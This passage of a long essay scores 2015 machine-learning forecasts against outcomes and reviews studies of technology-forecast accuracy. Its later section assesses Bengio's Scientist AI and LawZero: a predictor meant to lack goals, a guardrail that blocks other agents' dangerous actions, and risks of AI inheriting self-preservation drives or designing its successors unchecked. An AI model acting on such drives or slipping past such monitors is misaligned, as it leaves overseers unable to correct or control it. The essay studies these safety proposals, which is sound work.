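The closest comparison is *Deep learning*, a review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) in the same issue of *Nature* as Ghahramani's. (Bengio later proposed Scientist AI.) Its closing section contains forecasts about unlabelled data, vision, language and reasoning.

In 2015 most of deep learning's successes came from supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled with the right answer. LeCun and colleagues expected unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, to become "far more important in the longer term". They were right, because language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. Gureckis Lab's *Intro to RL*, a university course page, classes most of these models as unsupervised because they learn by predicting the next word.

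The forecast was not obvious. The deep learning researcher Roland Memisevic, in a post for the conference organiser RE•WORK, recalls a conversation in spring 2015 with Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI later that year. Sutskever suggested that unsupervised learning as people then practised it might be "completely misguided and wrong". He doubted the usual method of training networks to reconstruct their own inputs.

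LeCun and colleagues' forecast about unsupervised learning was right about the goal and partly right about the methods. The papers they cite on the subject describe Boltzmann machines, autoencoders and similar methods, several of them probabilistic, but none describes training a network to predict the next word. The cited method closest to today's is the denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore a damaged input, much as BERT restores hidden words and a diffusion model removes noise from an image.

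The forecast about vision did worse. LeCun and colleagues expected much of the progress to come from combining convolutional networks, which detect the same patterns in every part of a picture, with recurrent networks, which take input one piece at a time and keep a running summary of it. The combined system would move a small, sharp window around the picture, as the human eye does, and would learn where to move it through reinforcement learning.

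Computer vision improved enormously, but the leading systems usually process the whole picture at once. Many use the transformer, a 2017 design with no recurrent part. The Next Web (2021) reported that researchers had started applying transformers to vision, sometimes together with convolutional networks. Something like the 2015 idea returned in 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model learned to crop and enlarge parts of a picture while reasoning about it, but this accounts for too little of the progress in vision to make the forecast correct.

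LeCun and colleagues expected a large impact in language "over the next few years", the closest any of the four forecasts comes to a date. They thought recurrent networks would become much better once they learned to attend to one part of a text at a time. Google's translation service switched to a recurrent network with attention in 2016, so this forecast was correct. The transformer, introduced a year later, used attention without recurrence, so the same forecast made for ten years would have been wrong about the type of network.

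The last forecast is that major progress in AI will "ultimately" come from systems that combine representation learning, in which a network learns useful features itself, with complex reasoning. In their 2021 lecture *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton still treated tasks that require a deliberate series of steps as an open challenge, so the forecast would probably have counted as a miss then. It counts as a hit by 2026, when the reasoning models described earlier were solving research-level mathematics.

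LeCun and colleagues also wanted operations on large vectors to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols. This has only partly happened, because reasoning models write out their steps in words and often use ordinary programs for exact calculations.

These forecasts are no more precise than Ghahramani's. "Ultimately" is not a date, "major progress" has no threshold, and none of the forecasts includes a probability. Early on, the review predicts more successes soon because deep learning needs little engineering by hand and can easily use more data and computation, whereas Ghahramani's case rested partly on how an ideal system should reason. Resources turned out to matter more in this case, though one comparison can't show that arguments from resources are generally more reliable.

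### Reinforcement learning and the wider field

Michael Littman of Brown University reviewed reinforcement learning in the same issue. A reinforcement learning program learns from rewards for its actions, without anyone showing it the right ones. He described a growing range of practical uses and discussed two research directions that are easy to follow up: how to find a suitable reward, and whether reinforcement learning is a good model of how people and animals learn.

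Both directions did well. Developers of language models now commonly base the reward on human feedback, and the leading reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that the second direction, the study of reinforcement learning in psychology and neuroscience, "has since exploded". According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the same principles can explain both behaviour and activity in neural circuits.

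This prediction was safer than it may seem, because some of the growth came before Littman's review. Researchers had connected the brain chemical dopamine with reinforcement learning in the 1990s, and the encyclopedia's "since" refers to work published by 2009.

In July 2015 Michael Jordan and Tom Mitchell published a review of machine learning as a whole in *Science*. They had less at stake in any one method, so their forecasts are broad. They thought machine learning would probably be among the most transformative technologies of the century, which looks right so far but can't be fully judged until 2100. They also thought that new methods might let people and machines analyse complex data together. Language-model agents now do this, so the forecast was correct, although they had said only that it might happen.

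Jordan and Mitchell described a system that would telephone anyone who had recently been near a person admitted to hospital with an infectious disease. They considered it feasible with the data already online and thought that laws and customs stood in the way. Five years later, many governments introduced contact-tracing apps for Covid-19 and argued over privacy. This passage looks the most prophetic, and a generous scorer could count it as a successful prediction, but Jordan and Mitchell were only illustrating a trade-off, not making a forecast.

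### Radiologists, capsules and a wall

Some predictions by deep learning's advocates were also clearly wrong. At a conference in Toronto in October 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. It had not done so by 2021. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in radiology. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing.

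After ten years, the narrower claim is partly true. Programs match or beat radiologists on some well-defined tasks, such as finding one kind of abnormality in one kind of scan, but they haven't taken over the job. Hinton's remark is more useful than most of the forecasts from this period because it had a date and a consequence that people could check, which also makes it easier to mock. A 2016 forecast that deep learning would "play a central role" in radiology would have held up better but given hospitals much less information.

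A year later, Hinton, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst published a new design called the capsule network. A capsule is a group of units that represents part of an object, including its position and angle. In a picture of a face, the capsules for the nose and the mouth each predict where the whole face should be, and the network detects a face if the predictions agree. The design was supposed to handle unfamiliar viewpoints better than ordinary convolutional networks, which discard much of the information about position.

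Sabour and colleagues argued that the way capsules represent objects gave fundamental reasons to believe in the approach. They added that it would probably need many more small insights before it could outperform a mature technology. By 2026 the leading vision systems did not use capsules. The argument resembles the one for Bayesian networks. Each method was expected to outperform competing methods once its engineering improved, because it represented something important that they left out, but the competing methods improved faster.

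Forecasts by critics of deep learning should be judged the same way. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall", and cited the capsule paper as a sign that Hinton had begun to imply this too. The forecast was wrong, because deep networks continued to progress over the next eight years. Later systems learned in new ways, including through reinforcement learning, but they were still deep networks.

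The table separates each goal from the method that was supposed to reach it.

| Source | Forecast | Horizon | Goal | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues | Unsupervised learning becomes far more important | "Longer term" | Hit | Partial hit |
| LeCun and colleagues | Vision improves through networks that learn where to look | None | Hit | Miss |
| LeCun and colleagues | Recurrent networks with attention transform language tasks | "Next few years" | Hit | Hit |
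| LeCun and colleagues | Learned representations combine with complex reasoning | "Ultimately" | Hit | Partial hit |
| Littman | Reinforcement learning finds more practical uses | None | Hit | Hit |
| Jordan and Mitchell | People and machines analyse data together | None | Hit | None named |
| Hinton | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Miss by 2021, partial hit by 2026 | Hit |
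| Sabour and colleagues | Capsules overtake ordinary vision networks | None | Hit | Miss |
| Marcus | Deep learning approaches a wall | Soon | Miss | None named |

The predicted goals fared much better than the predicted methods, as they did in Ghahramani's research areas. Part of the remaining difference between the camps comes from how broad each label is. "Deep learning" includes almost any network with many layers, so its advocates could be wrong about recurrent networks and capsules and still be right about deep learning. "Probabilistic modelling" is just as broad if read loosely, and in that sense Ghahramani was right too. The strict reading requires a posterior over models, which is more fairly compared with a commitment to a particular design.

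The comparison is still slightly unfavourable to the Bayesian forecasts. A capsule network is one design among many, while Bayesian inference is a general principle that engineers could have applied to recurrent networks, transformers or any other design. It therefore had more chances to succeed, but it did not become established in the leading systems of any of these kinds.

Competition between the approaches also matters. If advocates of four methods each forecast that theirs will dominate, at least three will be wrong, however careful they are. Forecasts that a goal will be reached don't exclude one another in this way.

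### What larger studies found

The largest body of evidence comes from research for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method, subject and horizon, were related to its accuracy. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on judgement, and accuracy was higher for short-range forecasts than for long-range ones.

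This study counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 2015 for 2025 would succeed if the event came between 2022 and 2028. About 38% or 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead met this test, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more did, even though the rule gives long-range forecasts a wider window.

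Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much more favorable result. They took 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior army scientists rated the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76.

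These findings don't really conflict, because Kott and Perconti judged forecasts by a looser standard. They counted a forecast as true if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had a fully tested system, a product on sale or even an experimental version in use. The system could have arrived a decade early. They didn't require wide adoption, because that depends on markets and competition as well as on the technology.

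By that rule, a 2015 forecast of working Bayesian neural networks would be a success, because researchers have built and tested them and released software for them. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to areas where research was still active and making progress, and Bayesian deep learning would pass that test too. The forecasts about probabilistic machine learning failed on a harder question, whether the method would prevail over its competitors, so the 76% figure is a poor benchmark for them.

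Older studies fall between these results. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Kott and Perconti also describe a study of 18 scenarios for mental health care. In 1981, forecasters had predicted that nine of them would happen within 30 years and nine wouldn't. They were right about 13, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

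| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technological events | 1–10 | Happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technological events | 11 or more | Happened close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | About 20–30 | Existed by 2020 | 76% on average |
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
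| Mental health study | 18 scenarios | 30 | Happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |

Computing is consistently easier to forecast than other fields. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for technologies with physical effects, such as guns and armour. Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

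That explanation fits the 2015 record quite well. Deep learning's advocates could extend a trend of networks improving with more data and computation. Advocates of Bayesian networks had no comparable trend of posteriors becoming more useful as networks grew, so they were forecasting that one would begin.

### Vague forecasts and missing baselines

Published success rates cover only forecasts specific enough to score, because researchers discard the vague ones first. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives figures for a study in which one of Fye's co-authors extended the defence research. Analysts found 2,279 forecasts in 300 documents, considered 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055, or 46% of the total. They concluded that the attributes they had recorded weren't enough to predict which forecasts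 would be accurate.

Kott and Perconti likewise excluded statements as vague as "growing role of information", and would presumably have excluded "will continue to play a central role". They also removed forecasters' hedges, so a prediction that a technology might be available by 2020 became a prediction that it would be. Gal's claim that model uncertainty "might be key" to safety in some uses would have become a claim that it is key. Removing hedges makes forecasts easier to score, but it penalises forecasters for confidence they didn't express.

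Kott and Perconti's list of 81 forecasts also includes one that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms and another that an aerial gunship would carry one, so a score of 100% was impossible. More seriously, as they acknowledge, they didn't count important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention. Similarly, a scorer who checks only what the reviews of 2015 predicted will miss that none of them foresaw the transformer.

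Muehlhauser found these problems throughout the literature when he reviewed long-range forecasting in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Besides the imprecision described earlier, he lists weak incentives for accuracy and, in most cases, the lack of a simple baseline for comparison. Without a baseline, readers can't tell whether a success rate of 76% is impressive. If three quarters of the technologies on a list are already in development, predicting that all of them will arrive may take no skill.

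One reader of Muehlhauser's review objected that the question of whether long-range forecasting is feasible is too broad, since some forecasting questions are trivially easy and others hopeless. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the studies above. The type of claim, whether about a capability, a date or a winning method, is a better guide to a forecast's chance of success than the average for all technology forecasts.

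### Experts on their own field

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. Forecasts that got the timing wrong were as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But the study groups forecasts by method and doesn't separate disinterested experts from advocates who forecast success for their own work. Most of the forecasters in the sample of predictions about probabilistic machine learning were advocates.

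In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI and extracted 95 dates for the arrival of human-level AI. More than a third of these dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. The study is also often cited for finding that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study therefore provides little evidence about the value of expertise. It also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because many of the dates were still in the future.

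Recent forecasts with stated probabilities are easier to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely it was that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. On this question the experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

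Even short-range forecasts have been inaccurate. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score an AI model would achieve by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%.

The mathematics forecasts were too low, whereas the Bayesian forecasters expected too much. The mathematics forecasts were about what any AI system could do, whatever method it used. People can underestimate how fast a whole field will advance and still overestimate what their preferred method will contribute.

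### Scoring with hindsight

Anyone who scores the forecasts of 2015 in 2026 already knows about large language models. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing an outcome distorts people's judgement of how likely it was, an effect called hindsight bias. He gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. When they judged how likely each possible outcome had been, those who had been told an outcome tended to give it a higher probability, even when they were trying to ignore what they had been told.

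Hindsight bias can affect how people score forecasts by changing how they read a word. A reader who knows how language models learn will take "unsupervised learning" to include predicting the next word, while a reader in 2015 who followed the citations in *Deep learning* would have thought first of Boltzmann machines and autoencoders. Knowing about language models also makes "central" in Ghahramani's last sentence sound like a claim about chatbots, which barely existed when he wrote it.

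Hindsight also affects how much credit a correct forecast seems to deserve. The rise of deep learning looks inevitable now, so forecasts of it seem easy, while the forecasts for Bayesian networks seem naive. Yet even Sutskever, a leading deep learning researcher, had doubts in 2015 about one of the field's most successful ideas.

Several scorers are better than one, though they don't remove the problem. Of the eight army scientists who rated the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six called it entirely true, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it zero. They would probably have disagreed more about whether a research method had become central, which is harder to judge than whether a machine exists. It would be better for one person to write down, from the text alone, what would count as success, and for someone else to check the outcome. Nobody can now write those criteria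 for 2015 forecasts without knowing how things turned out, but it is still possible for forecasts made today.

The choice of texts is a separate problem. The reviews in *Nature* have an advantage here because the editors commissioned them before anyone knew which approach would succeed. But the issue also contained reviews on subjects such as soft robots, small drones and evolutionary computation, which improves designs by mutation and selection. The review of evolutionary computation said the field was entering a new phase in which physical machines would evolve, but this was still a small area of research in 2026. Including that review would make the advocates of 2015 look less successful as a group.

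The other cases are subject to selection bias. People remember Hinton's remark about radiologists because it was wrong, and they read *Deep learning* because the approach it describes succeeded. A success rate calculated from these few texts would partly measure which forecasts people still talk about.

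## What is forecast for Scientist AI and how far to discount it

LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The record of the 2015 forecasts gives little reason to doubt that a prototype will appear, but good reason to doubt that Scientist AI will soon match the leading AI agents. Those agents may also become dangerous before Scientist AI is ready.

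### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed Scientist AI in a February 2025 paper. According to the abstract on LawZero's research page, AI agents that plan and act on their own carry risks ranging from misuse to a permanent loss of human control, and current training methods contribute to these risks. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio says that pretraining on human text can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and that reinforcement learning can give a system goals that nobody chose.

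Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but with different labels. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat would enter the training data as a "communication act", a record that someone made this claim at a certain place and time. A much smaller set of statements, such as proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs, would enter as facts. The network has to explain why people wrote what they did, and the possible explanations always include that the claim is true. If a shared false belief explains the flat-Earth pages better, the probability that the Earth is flat stays low, however often the claim appears.

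After training, the network takes a true-or-false statement and returns a probability. Users ask questions in the form reserved for facts, so the answer should describe the world rather than what a person would say. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, similar to the steps of a proof, and the network assigns each a probability.

The predictor is supposed to have no goals because training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Bengio compares it to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people react to it sensibly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this idea into a mathematical safety argument, which LawZero announced on 2 July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. Their main result is

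P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if it would cause a given harm with more than a set probability, even with a safety check on its answers. Among networks with random initial weights, R is the largest share that are dangerous at any one level of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

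The theorem doesn't give values for R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, which a network is unlikely to give by accident. They argue that C is small because nothing in training favours the networks that would give such answers. Both arguments are plausible, but a reader who doubts either can accept the proof and still reject the conclusion. In the interview, Bengio puts the level of safety he proposes at about 99.999%, a figure that would require estimates of both R and C.

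The paper also leaves out several ways a real system could do harm, including errors caused by too little data or computation, misuse by people, and agents that developers build on top of the predictor. Its claims about accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. The paper lists requirements for the step that sorts text into facts and communication acts, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm.

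### Three separate forecasts

The easiest forecast to fulfil is that LawZero will build a guardrail, a system that checks the proposed actions of other companies' AI agents and blocks the dangerous ones. The guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without an action, and blocks the action if the ratio exceeds a threshold set by people. For example, an action that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3% roughly triples the odds.

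LawZero could make such a guardrail by taking an existing open-weight model and training it further with the new objective and the relabelled text. This is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, but Bengio says it loses the mathematical guarantee, because the original training taught the model to imitate people. He hopes to show that the model becomes steadily more honest with this extra training, without losing ability.

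That will be hard to show, because in LawZero's early experiments most open-weight models scored worse on standard tests after a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A fall in scores would therefore not prove that the new objective had damaged the model. A fair experiment would compare the model with a second copy given the same amount of ordinary further training.

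Keeping the guarantee means training a network from scratch. LawZero intends to do this first with models of fewer than about 10 billion weights and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. These models will be too small to compete commercially. Bengio hopes good results will persuade companies or governments to spend the billions of dollars that a full-scale version would need. He gives no date for the full-scale version but says the approach won't take a decade.

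The hardest forecast is that Scientist AI will match the leading agents. A predictor can in principle become an agent if a program repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a user's goal without causing harm. Bengio thinks the same mathematics can make such an agent safe, though the 2026 paper doesn't cover this. He says the agent would need about as much computation as the leading models, more than LawZero could afford, and might take "more years than months".

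Bengio even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same resources. He argues that it would have to break its reasoning into statements that can be checked, and that a model which learns causes copes better when circumstances change. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubts this because companies would presumably be investing in the method if it promised better results. Bengio replies that the companies are busy competing with one another and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He has since published it, so continued lack of interest from the companies would now be somewhat stronger evidence against his claim.

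| Forecast | Timing | Mathematical guarantee | A criterion that a scorer could fix now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guardrail made from an existing model | First products in 2027 | Lost | By the end of 2027, it blocks more harmful actions than an ordinary monitor made from the same model, with no more false alarms |
| A predictor trained from scratch | Less than a decade | Kept, if the assumptions hold | By the end of 2028, a small version is more honest than an ordinary model of the same size and about as capable |
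| Parity with the leading agents | "More years than months" | Expected, but not in the 2026 paper | By the end of 2030, an agent of this kind scores within 10% of the best on a major public test |

The dates in the last column are debatable, but judging the forecasts requires some such criteria. The 2027 forecast comes from Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a sympathetic magazine article from November 2026. The article says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its "first working products" but doesn't say what they must be able to do, so almost any demonstration would fit the description.

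LawZero has more money for these plans than it did a year ago. It had raised a little over US$35 million from donors, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In April 2026 Bengio expected the total to reach hundreds of millions "pretty soon". On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. The money will pay for a Berlin office and for computing in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to Riehl (2026), *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

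Bengio's forecast about funding was therefore broadly right, though he was already negotiating with governments when he made it, and "up to" means the final sum could be lower. He thinks hundreds of millions are enough for a proof of concept. That makes the first forecast in the table and a small-scale version of the second more likely to come true, but hardly affects the third.

### How the plan compares with 2015

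In both Bengio's case and Ghahramani's, the theory came well before any results at scale. Ghahramani cited arguments about how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty, and Bengio cites a theorem about what a certain kind of training should produce. Neither is evidence that the resulting system will be better than others that cost the same. LawZero's research page describes experiments on models with 8 to 32 billion weights, but these tested whether existing models can detect dropout or noise in their own activity, not whether the new training works.

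Both men were also forecasting success for their own work. Bengio says that people, "including me", want to feel good about their work, and that this creates a bias. He makes this point mainly to explain why staff at AI companies are optimistic about their own safety methods, but it applies equally to LawZero.

The technical plan is quite different, however. Scientist AI would have a single setting of its weights, which avoids the main computational burden of Bayesian neural networks. It would estimate a posterior over statements about the world, roughly as TabPFN does for small tables of data. If it succeeded, it would at least partly fulfil the strict reading of the old forecasts, by a route that hardly anyone proposed in 2015.

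Scientist AI would also use transformers and gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. Bengio says only the objective and how the data is presented change, so LawZero can adopt most improvements other developers make. Advocates of Bayesian networks and capsules had to improve their own designs while the rest of the field was improving a different one. LawZero has also promised products within about a year, whereas Ghahramani's forecast of a central role had no date.

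Bengio rejects reinforcement learning as a way to train the predictor, because he thinks rewards for results in the world make AI dangerous. The leading models of 2026, however, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Scientist AI could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, and Bengio points out that pretraining, which his method resembles more closely, has worked very well. But nobody has yet shown that learning from such records can replace learning from one's own trial and error. Whether Scientist AI can match the leading agents probably depends more on this than on anything in the theorem.

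Bengio's cost estimate also resembles Gal's "free" uncertainty, because Bengio doesn't expect training to cost much more than it does now. Using Scientist AI as a separate monitor could still roughly double the computation if it had to be as capable as the agent, though he thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller. The Explainer also adds computation, because the predictor has to evaluate several intermediate statements for each hard question.

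### What one success in five implies

A simple way to use the old record is to treat it as a series of trials. The starting figures in this calculation and the ones that follow are illustrative, but they show which assumptions matter. Suppose we count Ghahramani's five research areas as five forecasts and only Bayesian optimisation as a success. If we initially consider every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after s successes in n trials the probability that the next one succeeds is

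(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For one success in five this gives 2/7, or about 29%. With no record at all it would have been 1/2.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, apart from sharing the same unknown success rate. Ghahramani's five claims were not. They came from one person, in one article, and most of them relied on the same family of methods, so a single obstacle could defeat several of them together. Survey statisticians deal with a similar problem when they interview several members of one household. If the correlation between any two answers is ρ, then n answers are worth about

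n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasts are worth 1.67, and one success in five becomes a third of a success in 1.67 trials. The probability for the next forecast is then 1.33/3.67, or 36%. With a correlation of 1, the five count as one trial and the probability is 40%. The more the old claims depend on one another, the less they should move us from our starting point.

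The estimate depends heavily on that starting point, and an even chance is generous for a new research programme that aims to overtake an established technology. Suppose someone starts at 10% instead, as firmly as if they had seen one success in ten earlier cases. Adding Ghahramani's record of one success in five gives two successes in 15, or 13%. The record now raises the estimate, because its 20% success rate is above the starting 10%.

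The reading of "central" changes the estimate even more. On the strict reading, none of the five areas was a full hit, and the formula with equal starting chances gives 1/7, or 14%. On the loose reading, all five were hits, and it gives 6/7, or 86%. The strict figure is more relevant to parity with the leading agents, since that forecast also requires a particular method to prevail. Neither figure is much use for a prototype, because researchers built most of the systems forecast in 2015 and mainly failed to displace other methods with them.

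### What an advocate's forecast is worth

Scientist AI is designed to treat a person's claim as evidence that the person made it, and to ask how likely they would have been to make it if it were false. We can treat forecasts about Scientist AI the same way. Suppose we initially give it a 10% chance of reaching parity. Suppose also that its advocates would forecast success with a probability of 0.9 if success were coming, and 0.7 if it weren't. After hearing the forecast, the probability of success is

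(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 12.5%

The forecast adds only 2.5 percentage points because we would probably have heard it anyway. Even honest leaders of a research programme are usually optimistic about it, whether or not it will succeed.

The calculation should not be repeated for every supporter. The 2026 paper has 16 authors, who worked on it together and share most of their evidence. Counting each of them as a separate forecast with the same probabilities would raise the estimate from 10% to 86%. Agreement from a competitor, or from a researcher who had earlier criticised the plan, would be much stronger evidence, because they would be less likely to forecast success if the plan were going to fail.

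Experimental results can move the estimate much further. Suppose a small version trained from scratch has an 80% chance of passing a fair test of honesty and ability if the method will eventually reach parity, and a 20% chance if it won't. A pass would raise the 12.5% to 36%, and a failure would lower it to about 3%. LawZero's early deliverables are therefore useful even to people who doubt the whole plan, but how useful depends on the test. A demonstration that nearly any system could pass would provide as little evidence as the advocates' forecast does.

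### Whether Scientist AI would come in time

A safe system is of less use if it arrives after the danger it was meant to prevent. Suppose that Scientist AI eventually works, with a median wait of a years until a mature version exists, and that the median wait for dangerous agents is b years. The simplest model treats both as exponential waiting times, which means that the chance of arrival in the next month is the same however long we have already waited. The probability that Scientist AI arrives first is then

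b / (a + b)

If the median time to arrival is four years for Scientist AI and two for dangerous agents, the chance that Scientist AI arrives first is 2/6, or one third. Doubling the four years to allow for optimism lowers the chance to 2/10, or one fifth. The doubling is a guess, because most of the old forecasts had no dates and so can't be used to estimate how much to stretch a schedule.

Two years may be too long for the agents. The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its estimates on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better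 than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Bengio's most urgent request to companies is that they don't let untrusted AI design its successors. A superhuman AI researcher would presumably do that, so its arrival is a reasonable stand-in for the deadline, even though these forecasts are about ability and a capable system need not be dangerous. The middle of the 35–65% range implies a median of about a year for the broader milestone, so one year is a convenient figure for both.

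| Median wait for Scientist AI | Median wait for dangerous agents | Chance that Scientist AI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 years, after a deliberate slowdown | 50% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 33% |
| 8 years | 2 years | 20% |
| 4 years | 1 year | 20% |
| 8 years | 1 year | 11% |
| 1 year, guardrail only | 1 year | 50% |

The model is too favorable to Scientist AI in one respect, because it allows a mature version to arrive next month although LawZero has not yet trained even a small one at the scale it needs. If we rule out arrival in the first year but keep the median at four years, the chance that Scientist AI arrives before agents whose median arrival is one year away falls from 20% to about 13%.

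The group's forecasts need some discounting too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, moved the median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The large shift to 2027 followed less than three months later. Forecasts that move this much are a weak basis for planning around any one year, even though forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes.

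The main reason for the November shift was a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model, such a large effect by November had less than a 4% chance. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its study omits the evidence for this.

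The group has also scored its own earlier work. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. If progress also ran at 75% of the pace in the new forecasts, a forecast of one year would become 16 months, and Scientist AI's chance of coming first, assuming it has a median of four years, would rise from one fifth to one quarter.

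The two sets of forecasts still shouldn't be discounted equally. The AI Futures Project forecasts what AI will be able to do by any method, while LawZero forecasts that a particular method will work. In both Ghahramani's research areas and the forecasts of deep learning's advocates, the goals fared much better than the methods expected to achieve them. Judging both sets by that record would therefore delay the expected arrival of Scientist AI more than that of dangerous agents.

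AI could speed up LawZero's research as well. If it halved both waiting times, the chance of coming first would stay the same, because only their ratio matters. But AI can do little to speed up funding negotiations, and Bengio's warning about untrusted AI would limit how far LawZero could let other companies' models design its system.

The waiting times assume that the method works. If the chance of that is 12.5%, and the chance of arriving first is one third, the chance of both is about 4%. With eight years for Scientist AI and one for the agents, it falls to 1.4%. The guardrail has better prospects because it needs neither parity nor a new model trained from scratch. If it has, say, a 60% chance of working and an even chance of being ready in time, the chance of both is 30%. Bengio sees it as a way to reduce the risks somewhat while he works on the agent, so its success could also allow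 more time for the rest of the plan.

### Objections to using the record

The failures of Bayesian neural networks should count against Scientist AI, but less than they would against a new Bayesian neural network. Scientist AI isn't one, and LawZero doesn't have to run many networks for each answer, so the old problems with computation are largely irrelevant. But it could also lose to a rival design that improves faster, as capsule networks did, even though they had nothing to do with Bayesian inference. Scientist AI will have to compete with existing agents whose developers have enormous budgets and use reinforcement learning freely.

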